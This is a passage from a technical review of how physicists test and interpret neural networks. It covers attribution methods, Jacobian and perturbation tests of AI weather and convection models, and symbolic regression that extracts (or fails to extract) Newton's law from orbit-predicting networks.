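Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than chance. The proof uses the same freedom that the two pendulum laws have. A flexible model can behave in any chosen way near the example, yet vary further away so that the attribution takes any chosen value.

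The theorem requires a class of models that includes functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do, and a baseline that includes states outside the neighbourhood of the example. It does not apply if the researcher knows that the model is linear, so the result for the pipes still holds. The theorem also describes worst cases, and trained networks might not be among them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore considered a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the attribution at x = 1 had a different sign from the slope for at least a quarter of the curves.

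They also ran experiments on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, with ten networks for each. The tasks were to decide whether raising an input would raise the prediction, and whether the prediction was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, such as its slope there, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. These tests covered changes of up to 10% of an input's range, so Shapley values may still be useful for detecting a fault like the one in the pipes, where the question is how the prediction differs from a distant baseline.

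For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something much more direct, which is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the model's slope is never steeper than L, and a researcher wants to know whether changing one input by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. With n randomly chosen values of the input, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

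1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and the test never reports an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply if the effect may depend on several inputs at once, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten inputs. That is still affordable for most networks, which is a strong argument for running the model in place of interpreting an attribution.

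*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which holds even for extremely simple functions, where a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make ordinary attributions fail. It proposes giving one attribution to the whole group. For the pipes, both flows together would get a single value of 3. This value is correct under every model and for either treatment of the correlation, so grouping avoids a misleading answer. But the value no longer distinguishes the right law from the wrong ones, which makes grouping a poor way to find a fault inside the group.

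### Faults that nobody suspects

The engineer and the physicists knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't. They deliberately trained faulty image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added an artifact (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images for one class, so that a network could use it as a shortcut. They counted a model as faulty if adding the artifact to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and as normal if no artifact switched more than 10% of them.

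They tested attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation. One measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The other lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the user knew about the artifact and could see it in the image, attribution maps and the concept method detected the dependence on a tag or stripes, but did less well with the blurred background. When the artifact was unknown, no method reliably revealed it. Attribution maps also gave false alarms, highlighting an artifact in models that did not depend on it.

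The failure on unknown artifacts is expected, because an attribution divides the prediction for one image among its pixels. If that image has no hospital tag, there are no tag pixels to highlight, and the map from a faulty model can look much like one from a normal model. Adebayo and colleagues measured this similarity. Detecting the fault is even harder in practice, because users normally have no fault-free model for comparison.

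In a separate experiment, 200 people rated whether a dog classifier was ready for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. None of the explanations helped participants identify the faulty models unless the researchers had warned them about possible artifacts. Even then, only the concept method helped, and only when the artifacts were visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds directly to this work and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown artifacts after all. It proposes a score for comparing very different kinds of explanation on this task. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection, since a person looking at a few maps may not see a difference that a statistical score picks up.

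Knowing the relevant law helps physicists here, but they still have to think of what else the network might use. In the XY model, a physicist who expected the network to use vortices would still have had to think of the magnetization. For a visible artifact, Adebayo and colleagues advise first forming a hypothesis about the signal, then computing attributions for inputs that contain it and for the class it would favor.

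### Benchmarks with known attributions

If an attribution map looks wrong, the fault may lie in the model or in the attribution method. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a test that aims to separate the two, based on the task of predicting a regional climate from sea surface temperatures. They generated a million artificial temperature maps, each with 458 grid points and with the correlations between places found in real observations. The quantity to predict was a sum of separate contributions,

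y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈),

where xᵢ is the departure from the normal temperature at point i, and each Cᵢ is a bent line made of six straight pieces that passes through zero. With normal temperatures everywhere as the baseline, the correct attribution for point i is exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ). Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 of the maps and compared the output of several attribution methods with the correct values. They report systematic strengths and weaknesses that earlier applications had overlooked.

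Before this, researchers mostly judged attribution maps by eye. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that a map highlighting a cat's ears may look convincing without proving that the network used the ears. Comparing the map with a known answer avoids that problem, as long as the network has learned the function behind the data. They used a million examples, far more than any climate record offers, to get the network as close as possible to that function.

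When inputs are correlated, a network can score well on test data without meeting the condition. Suppose two neighbouring points have equally variable temperatures with a correlation of 0.95, and the true function is x₁ + x₂. A network that learns 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ has an R² of 0.999, yet its correct attributions differ from those of the true function by 20% at each point. An attribution method that described this network perfectly would look wrong on the benchmark. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that some discrepancy always remains because the network is not identical to the function.

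Two other benchmarks also use artificial data. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) tests explanations of convolutional networks on images that contain circular and square frames. Pixels in a circular frame count towards one class and those in a square frame towards the other, if the baseline is a blank image. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) covers Shapley values that account for correlations between inputs. Computing these values exactly requires the distribution of the unknown inputs for every set of known ones, and real data sets rarely have enough examples to estimate it. The benchmark's data have a known distribution, so researchers can compute the exact values and measure the error of an approximate method.

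The model itself can also have the additive form that makes attributions easy to check in a benchmark. In *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, Spielman and Zwolak (2026) discuss finding solitons, waves that keep their shape, in images of ultracold gases. They warn that a convolutional network may memorize imaging artifacts or background structure unrelated to solitons, and they describe maps such as class activation maps as heuristic visualizations. Their alternative is an explainable boosting machine, which sums learned functions of a few physically meaningful features, sometimes with terms for pairs of features. A physicist can plot each function to see exactly how it contributes, without a separate attribution method. Spielman and Zwolak report that such models can match and even surpass convolutional networks at classifying their images.

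This removes the doubt about what the model computes, at least when physicists already know which features to measure. The learned functions can still be wrong, since all three pipe models are also additive.

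## Checking how the model responds to physical changes

Bilodeau and colleagues recommended changing an input and rerunning the model as a more direct test than reading an attribution. When the inputs are physical quantities, theory often predicts the effect of the change, so the experiment can also test whether the model's response is physically correct. A researcher chooses a state, changes one quantity, such as the humidity at a certain height, and compares the resulting change in the output with theory. The response can have the wrong sign, size, location or timing. For example, the sign is wrong if warming the sea weakens a model's hurricane, and the timing is wrong if a disturbance over Japan alters the forecast for Chile an hour later, because no wind or wave in the atmosphere travels that fast.

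### Derivatives and finite changes

Let x be the list of inputs and f(x) the list of outputs. For a small change δ in the inputs,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ,

where J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes with the entries

Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ.

Each entry of the Jacobian is the change in output i per unit change in input j. For a linear model of the two water pipes, the Jacobian is the pair of weights, so comparing them with the correct values (1, 1) reveals the wrong laws.

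Deep-learning software computes these slopes by automatic differentiation. For a layer that computes ReLU(Ax + b), the Jacobian is the matrix A with a row of zeros for each unit that is switched off. The chain rule then gives the Jacobian of a network with m layers as a product,

J = Jₘ … J₂J₁.

The program can multiply forwards, to find how one change in the inputs affects every output, or backwards, to find how every input affects one output. Meteorologists do the same with physics-based models, and call the forward version a tangent-linear model and the backward version an adjoint. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) treats the tangent-linear model as equivalent to forward automatic differentiation. Writing an adjoint for a physics-based model takes a lot of specialist work, but neural network software already provides one. A global weather model with 73 variables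 on a quarter-degree grid has about 76 million inputs, and one backward calculation gives the slope of one output with respect to each of them.

Derivatives can mislead when a function has fine wiggles. Take

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

A model f can have a slope that swings between −9 and 11 even though raising its input x by 1 always raises f by between 0.98 and 1.02. A physicist who looked only at the slope might reject this model, although it responds correctly to any change of realistic size. Derivatives are also useless for a decision tree, whose output is constant except where it jumps. In both cases, changing the input by a realistic amount and running the model again is safer.

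Slopes estimated from finite changes also have errors. A large change mixes the slope with the curvature, and a tiny one can be lost to rounding. With 32-bit numbers and values near 1, a step of one millionth can put the estimated slope off by about 10%. It therefore makes sense to compare these estimates with derivatives from automatic differentiation. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026) did this for a physics-based regional weather model, using 500 random directions for each variable. The median difference ranged from 2.6% to 10%, depending on the variable and the size of the change. Approximate derivative rules, abrupt switches in the model's physics and finite-difference errors all contributed.

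### A convection network that crashed its simulation

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are too wide to represent individual storm clouds. A separate component, the parametrization, estimates how much the clouds heat and moisten each cell. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, trained a neural network to do this. Their data came from 80 days of a simulation of an ocean-covered planet with a grid spacing of 4 km, which they averaged over boxes 160 km wide. The network took the temperature and humidity at 34 heights in one column of air, along with the sea surface temperature and the incoming sunlight, and predicted the heating and moistening at each height.

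The network predicted these accurately from the recorded states. It also ran stably in a single column of air, where the surrounding winds followed the recorded data. But when Brenowitz and Bretherton connected it to a model that computes the winds, intense storms one grid cell wide appeared near the tropics, and the simulation crashed after six days.

To find out why, they computed the network's Jacobian for the average column at the equator. The predicted heating and moistening at every height depended strongly on the humidity near 200 millibars, about 12 km up. Adding one gram of water per kilogram of air there made the network predict drying of more than 10 grams per kilogram per day at every height below. Air that cold can hold only about a tenth of a gram of vapour per kilogram, so the effect of a realistic change is much smaller, but still far too strong.

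Brenowitz and Bretherton had two reasons for judging this dependence non-causal. First, storm clouds start near the ground and grow upwards, so the heating at a given height should depend mainly on the air below it. Second, Kuang had earlier disturbed a detailed cloud simulation, measured its response, and found mostly this pattern. The network could have learned the dependence from the data because storms carry water up to 12 km, where it lasts only about three hours, the same as the interval between the records. High humidity at that height is therefore a strong sign of rain below. The network used this humidity to predict the rain, even though the rain clouds cause the humidity.

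On recorded data this hardly matters, because the two always occur together. In the coupled simulation, though, the network's output affects its next input. A little extra moisture at 12 km makes the network predict more rain and more heating. The heated air rises and carries up more moisture, and the cycle repeats. The single-column tests could not reveal this because their winds did not respond to the heating.

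Brenowitz and Bretherton then trained a network without humidity above roughly 7 km or temperature above roughly 11 km as inputs. Its responses were about ten times smaller and mostly closer to Kuang's. Coupled simulations ran for up to 100 days without crashing. Over the first ten days, their errors in temperature and humidity were half those of a coarse simulation without a parametrization of storm clouds.

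The Jacobian had helped find the cause of the crash, and the new network was stable, but it still had other faults. Its rainfall varied too little from place to place, and average net rainfall in the tropics fell to 40% below the correct value within about ten days. The large overturning circulation between the equator and the subtropics lost half its strength.

### Coupling the response to waves

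A Jacobian for a single column doesn't include winds, so it cannot show whether a feedback will grow. *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues, 2020) therefore combines the Jacobian with simplified equations for gravity waves, in which air that moves up or down overshoots its resting height and swings back.

Let q, s and w be small disturbances in humidity, heat content and vertical wind at every height. The Jacobian turns q and s into extra heating and moistening. Rising air changes q and s by bringing up air from below, and warm air strengthens w. All these effects are linear, so for waves with horizontal wavenumber k they fit into one matrix:

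d/dt (q, s, w) = T(k) (q, s, w).

Each eigenvalue λ of T(k) corresponds to a wave with a fixed vertical shape. The wave's growth rate is the real part of λ, and its speed is minus the imaginary part of λ divided by k.

With all inputs included, many waves both moved and grew. One, 6,283 km long, travelled at 44 metres per second and grew at a rate of 1.29 per day. At that rate, a disturbance would become about 2,300 times larger in the six days before the simulation crashed. The wave's vertical structure did not resemble any known form of tropical weather.

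Brenowitz and colleagues then removed inputs by setting their entries in the Jacobian to zero, which let them test combinations of inputs without running the full simulation each time.

| Upper-level inputs kept | Fastest growing wave | Coupled simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | Not tested |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | Not tested |
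| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

Removing the upper-level humidity alone, which the Jacobian had suggested was the main problem, left even faster growing waves. Only removing both inputs eliminated the fast waves. Some stationary growing waves remained in every case, but they did not crash the stable version. Brenowitz and colleagues concluded that the danger comes from growing waves that travel faster than about 5 metres per second.

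The same remedy, removing the upper-level inputs, failed on another network, which was trained on a climate model that runs a small cloud simulation inside each grid cell. Every simulation coupled to this network crashed within about two weeks. The network's Jacobian was also very noisy. Even a sister network that ran stably for years had a Jacobian that implied growing waves that travelled faster than 300 metres per second, so a test based on the Jacobian would have rejected a usable model. As in the example with the wiggly function, the slope at one point did not describe the response to larger changes.

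Brenowitz and colleagues dealt with the noise by averaging the Jacobian over many randomly altered copies of the input. With alterations of 1%, the analysis correctly distinguished the two networks. The unstable one had many growing waves with speeds of 5 to 20 metres per second, and the stable one had only a few slow ones. The analysis also predicted that averaging over larger alterations would suppress the growing waves, especially at around 16%. In coupled simulations that averaged 128 predictions per cell, no run lasted longer than 21 days with alterations of 15% or less, but some ran for longer at 20%. This rough agreement is good evidence for the method, even though it ignores the Earth's rotation. Averaging is a poor remedy for the instability, however, because it pushes the inputs away from the training data.

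A test with more plausible inputs would probably have missed the original fault. Brenowitz and colleagues also grouped real columns by moisture and stability, averaged each group, and used the averages as inputs. The predicted rainfall rose steeply with moisture, as it does in observations. But in real columns, humidity at different heights tends to rise together, so a network that uses humidity at the wrong height can still predict the right rainfall. Although averages of real columns are much more plausible inputs than columns with a single altered value, they cannot be used to distinguish a cause from something that accompanies it.

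### Accurate forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

Kuang's cloud simulation did not exactly match the one that produced the first network's training data, so small differences between the network's responses and those of Kuang's simulation would have meant little. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* by using the same equations for the training data and the reference. They simulated a two-dimensional layer of fluid heated from below, trained four kinds of network on the results, and built an adjoint of the simulation.

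All four networks forecast the flow well, with average errors below about 12% after 100 steps. Chen and colleagues then examined how the average temperature in a small region at step 20 depends on earlier temperatures and velocities. According to the adjoint, this average depends on a long band of fluid upstream, at the edge of a plume that later drifts into the region. The networks' derivatives often looked very different from the adjoint result.

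| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Error in sensitivity | Similarity of pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

Three of the four networks had errors above 1, so they did worse than a map of zeros, which would show no upstream influence at all. The similarity is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The Swin Transformer made the second-best forecasts, but it broke the upstream band into patches of mixed sign.

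As with the wiggly function, these derivatives might not describe how the networks really behave, so Chen and colleagues checked by making finite changes to the starting state. Each network responded much as its own derivatives predicted, and the Swin Transformer's responses were the furthest from the true ones. Such a network would give wrong estimates of how uncertainty in today's measurements affects the forecast.

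Forecasting centres also use derivatives to adjust a model's starting state to fit observations. *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks* (2026) describes a neural network that estimates the drag caused by small atmospheric waves inside the China Meteorological Administration's global forecast model. Adjusting the starting state required tangent-linear and adjoint versions of the network, which use its derivatives. If those derivatives were wrong, the centre could adjust the starting state in the wrong direction, even if the network's predictions were accurate.

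Real climate problems rarely have a matched adjoint. Chen and colleagues also examined a network that forecasts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 20 months ahead. They checked whether its sensitivities were consistent across events, agreed with its responses to finite changes and matched the known precursors of El Niño. The network passed all three checks, but a network that consistently uses the wrong signal could also pass the first two, because only the third compares the network with nature. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) also checks the derivatives of generative climate models against finite changes, and cautions that a model that fits the data well may still have uninformative derivatives.

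### Disturbing an average atmosphere

Researchers can also start from a textbook problem whose answer they already know. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any state in the training data. Because the model would drift away from this average by itself, they subtracted the drift at every step:

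x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

Here N is the weather model, x̄ is the average state, and f is an optional source, such as steady heating. Without a disturbance the atmosphere stays at x̄, so any change comes from the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam found that the effects of a local disturbance spread outwards at plausible speeds. They had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, since nothing in the training prevents this.

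In the hardest test, they lowered the 500-millibar pressure surface by 100 metres over part of the North Pacific and left the wind unchanged. Air should first flow towards the low pressure, then turn as the Earth's rotation deflects it, until it blows around the low. The turn should take several hours at that latitude. They used versions of Pangu-Weather trained separately to forecast one, three and six hours ahead.

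| Time | Depth of the low | Change in the wind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 m | None |
| 1 hour | 89 m | About 5 m/s, towards the low |
| 3 hours | 74 m | About 10 m/s, turning clockwise |
| 6 hours | 58 m | Nearly parallel to the height contours |

The other three tests also gave sensible results. Steady heating of 0.1 °C per day in the tropics produced the expected local wind pattern and waves that reached higher latitudes. A disturbance near Japan grew into storms with realistic fronts, and the storms were much weaker in summer conditions. Low-pressure areas in the tropical Atlantic became hurricanes only if they started more than about 5 millibars deep. One that had grown rapidly in moist air died out when Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour.

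One clear fault was a jump in the forecast whenever it switched from one version of the model to another. Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so they could judge only whether the responses looked right. They might have missed a 30% error in a wave's speed or strength.

### Tracing a storm back to its origins

In February 2010, cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) used the storm to test the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), another AI weather model. They ran a 36-hour forecast and differentiated the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay with respect to the starting state. They compared the result with one from an earlier study, which used the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model.

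The two maps were very similar. In both, the storm's strength depended mainly on a narrow filament of moist air west of Portugal, and the sensitivity to the north–south wind had the same S shape. When Baño-Medina and colleagues changed the starting state according to these sensitivities, by amounts comparable to normal measurement errors, the storm strengthened. Reversing the changes weakened it by about as much. Moving the changes 20 degrees west, into an area of low sensitivity, had almost no effect.

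Other results looked less physical. Near-surface wind energy also depended on humidity high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues knew of no physical reason for this. They suspect a spurious correlation. This resembles the case of the convection network, except that nobody has traced the cause here. SFNO also depended very strongly on geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces, which partly masked the influence of other variables. The same happened for two typhoons. In the altered forecasts, surface pressure changed less than in COAMPS, which suggests that the model does not link its variables quite correctly.

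The SFNO comparison was only qualitative, because the two models have different grids, variables and starting data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) summarises a similar test, which compared GraphCast and NeuralGCM with a conventional weather model. GraphCast did less well than SFNO. Its sensitivities stayed partly at the location of the disturbance when they should have moved upstream, and its sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too large. NeuralGCM, a hybrid model with physical equations for the air's motion, had noise between vertical levels. A good result for SFNO on one storm is therefore little reason to trust another model's sensitivities. Chen and colleagues add that differences in grid or starting data can cause discrepancies in such comparisons even when the learned slopes are right.

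### Impossible states and uncertain expectations

Changing only one quantity can create an impossible state, as can mixing inputs to compute Shapley values. Hakim and Masanam's low-pressure system without a matching wind and their atmosphere without water vapour are examples. These tests are still useful because theory clearly predicts the response in both cases, but such a prediction is not always available.

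More realistic disturbances reduce this risk. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tests GraphCast and three other AI weather models with temperature changes that vary smoothly with height and match the size of typical errors at each level. For wind, it derives both horizontal components of the change from a single stream function, so the change does not make air pile up anywhere. However, because several quantities change together, it is harder to tell which one caused the response.

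A model with the correct slope may also respond wrongly to larger changes. In Pangu-Weather, the slope at zero disturbance would not have shown that hurricanes grow once the initial low is deep enough. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) searched for the initial change, up to a given size, that most alters an AI model's forecast of the cyclone Chanthu. As the size limit rose, the most effective change spread over wider and more distant regions. A derivative of any model describes only very small changes, so Baño-Medina and colleagues seem too generous when they write that derivatives of AI models are free of the linear assumptions behind an adjoint and could therefore work for forecasts beyond five days.

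All of these tests also depend on a trusted expectation of how the model should respond. That expectation is strongest when it comes from a conservation law or a matched adjoint, and weaker when researchers form it after seeing the result. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) found that the error in a forecast of Hurricane Ian was sensitive to surface temperature, and explained that warm seas strengthen hurricanes. This explanation is reasonable, but it would have fitted a sensitivity half or twice as large equally well. For weather beyond the historical record, even experts may not know how large the response should be.

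Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, object that such studies are specific to one scenario and one model, and do not explain how a model makes its predictions. MacMillan and Ouellette applied the same kind of test to GraphCast's internal activations instead of its inputs when they strengthened its hurricane feature.

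## Extracting the learned law: the planetary orbit experiments

Changing the inputs tests a model in one state at a time. If a short formula reproduced the model's outputs, a physicist could use it to work out the model's behaviour in every state, including those absent from the data. Symbolic regression searches for such a formula, using either raw data or the outputs of a trained network. Planetary orbits make a good test case because the correct formula is already known.

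### How the search works

Ordinary curve fitting starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts its constants. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. The researcher chooses building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and sine, and a program combines them with variables and constants into candidate formulas. With M symbols to choose from, there are Mᴸ strings of length L, so 10 symbols give ten billion strings of length 10. Gradient descent cannot search through them because symbols cannot be varied continuously. Programs such as PySR instead alter and recombine formulas over many rounds and keep the ones that do well.

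A longer formula can nearly always fit more closely, so the program also counts symbols. Suppose a network has learned the pendulum's restoring force for angles up to 90 degrees, with random errors of about 0.001. Some candidates for its formula are:

| Formula | Symbols | Mean squared error up to 90° | Force at 150° (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 0.049 | 2.62 |
| sin θ | 2 | 0.000001 | 0.50 |
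| 0.774θ | 3 | 0.0072 | 2.03 |
| θ(0.989 − 0.145θ²) | 9 | 0.000009 | −0.01 |

PySR scores a formula by how much it improves on the next simpler one, divided by the added complexity. Going from θ to sin θ adds one symbol and removes almost all the error, so PySR readily selects sin θ. But if the researcher leaves sine out of the building blocks, PySR may well choose the last formula, which is very accurate up to 90 degrees but predicts practically no force at 150 degrees. An extracted formula can therefore be partially correct too, but a reader can see the problem because the cubic term grows without limit and the real force never exceeds 1.

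### A probability of 1.839

*Using machine learning to find exact analytic solutions* (Ashhab, 2023) gives a real example from quantum physics. When a changing magnetic field carries a two-state system past a point where the energies of the two states nearly meet, the system may switch states. In Ashhab's version, the system can also pass energy to an oscillator. The quantity of interest is the probability that the system switches and the oscillator ends up with no extra energy, which depends on x, the speed of the change divided by the square of the energy gap.

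Ashhab calculated this probability numerically for 101 speeds and gave the results to a symbolic regression program called AI Feynman. With a strong link to the oscillator, the program's best formula was

P ≈ 0.028779 / (x + 0.015649).

The exact law is P = 1 − exp(−0.02877/x), so the two can be compared directly.

| x | Exact probability | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
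| 0.03 | 0.617 | 0.630 |
| 0.01 | 0.944 | 1.122 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 1.839 |

For very slow changes, the data level off at 1, but the formula rises to 1.839, which is impossible for a probability. The formula exceeds 1 only when x is below about 0.013, which includes just the three slowest of the 101 speeds, so the fault barely affects an average over all of them. Anyone who reads the formula can find the fault by setting x to zero.

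Ashhab recommends building such limits into the search as constraints and calculating extra data points where the candidate formulas disagree. Precisely calculated data also allow a stricter test than noisy measurements, because any error larger than the numerical error rules out a formula. When the link to the oscillator was weaker, the program's best formula was wrong by up to 0.045, more than a thousand times the numerical error. The program missed the exact law in this case, although that law is simpler than some of the formulas the program suggested.

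### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Searching the data directly for a formula becomes too slow when many bodies interact. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) proposed training a network first and then looking for a formula for one part of it. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to real positions of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all.

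Their network gives each body i an adjustable number vᵢ. One component, f, takes the numbers of two bodies and the displacement rᵢⱼ between them, and returns a vector. The acceleration of body i is then

aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) Σⱼ f(vᵢ, vⱼ, rᵢⱼ),

and the vector on one body of a pair is always the exact opposite of the vector on the other. These two rules are Newton's second and third laws of motion. They force f to play the part of a force and vᵢ the part of a mass, but they don't say how the force depends on mass or distance.

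Lemos and colleagues trained the network on 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals. They then ran PySR on 500 outputs of f, allowing only the four operations of arithmetic. Of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the best score was Newton's law of gravity,

F = −G m₁m₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the displacement and r its length. The masses that the network had learned were off by about 9% on average. When the researchers put the formula in place of f and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies such as small moons, which hardly affect the motion of anything else, so the data contain almost no information about their masses.

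Lemos and colleagues say the method worked only because they had built in Newton's two laws and spherical symmetry. The network's simulated orbits began to drift from the real ones after several months, and the formula's orbits were more accurate. The search had left the network's errors out of the formula, so a physicist who checked the network by looking only at the correct formula would have missed the drift.

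### A transformer that predicts orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried the same problem without building Newton's laws into the architecture. They compare the task to the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions, while Newton found the force that produces the ellipses and also explains other kinds of motion.

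The model was a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with 109 million parameters. Its training data were ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. It received the planets' positions in sequence, at intervals of either a week or six months, and learned to predict the next one. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse.

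On new solar systems, the network's R² was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get on this task, because guessing that a planet has not moved since the last observation already gives about 0.998 when R² is calculated relative to the average position in each orbit. But the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of this guess one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

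Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a new task, in this case outputting the force on the planet. They supplied 1% of the true forces for the eight planets of our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and ran PySR on five samples of 1,000 predictions. The formulas below leave out a constant factor; r is the distance, and m₁ and m₂ are the two masses.

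| Sample | Formula for the strength of the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these could be a law of gravity. Three leave out distance. They also can't vary by more than a factor of two, because the cosine of a number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1. The real force changes almost 20,000-fold with distance alone between the smallest and largest orbits. The fourth formula is negative for half of its inputs, but the strength of a force can't be negative.

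To check the method, Vafa and colleagues built a comparison model that receives the true distances, velocities and masses, and predicts the force by averaging the forces in the two most similar examples. PySR recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it closely.

They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This seems too strong, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. The differences between the formulas must therefore come from the points that PySR happened to receive. The formulas are better evidence that the network's predictions follow no simple law than that the network contains five separate laws.

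The comparison model also had an advantage, because the strength of the force depends on the planet's mass, which the recorded positions barely reveal. A planet with a thousandth of its star's mass, at Jupiter's distance, moves the star by about 0.005 AU, roughly a third of a bin. Vafa and colleagues reduced this difficulty by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Two of their other results are less affected by it. In the experiment on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses, and the network still failed. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. Its formula was proportional to m₁/exp(r), which correctly decreases with distance, but at the wrong rate, and omits the second mass.

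A smaller experiment with three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave mostly poor results too. Each model received 450 positions and 10 force values per solar system, without being told that the values were forces. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result may be out of date.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on a planet's state, so Vafa and colleagues designed a broader test. Their inductive bias probe measures how a network extrapolates when it learns many new tasks from very few examples.

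In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the simplest test system to a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "right", "left" or "stay" with each move, and the network learns to predict the next call. The state is the pad the frog is on. If the frog starts at the left end, "right, right, left" and "stay, right" lead to the same pad, so these different inputs share a state.

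To run the probe, the researchers label each pad 0 or 1 at random. They fine-tune the network on 100 examples and then ask it for the labels of other sequences. They do this with 100 different data sets. Let m(x) be the fine-tuned network's answer to a sequence x, and φ(x) the state that x leads to. The two measures are

R-IB = probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′),

D-IB = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

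R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs with different states. Both are necessary, because a network that always outputs 0 treats inputs with the same state alike without distinguishing any states. Different pads can also share a label by chance, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures to make 1 the best possible value. With five pads, their transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, although its predicted moves were always legal.

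The state of an orbit is a list of continuous numbers, so two orbits almost never have exactly the same state. The researchers therefore checked whether inputs with similar states got similar answers on the new tasks, which were random linear functions of the state. A model given the true state served as the standard. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

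An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks use instead. A transformer trained on lists of moves proposed a legal next move 99.9% of the time, but scored only about 0.7 and 0.6 on the probe. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, probably because a network doesn't need to tell those boards apart to predict the next move well.

### What fine-tuning can reveal

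All these tests fine-tune the network before measuring anything, so they may reveal what it learns from the extra training rather than what it already computes. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with few examples it may favour whichever internal quantity is easiest to use. A network could compute the sun's pull while predicting an orbit and still fail to connect that result to a new output.

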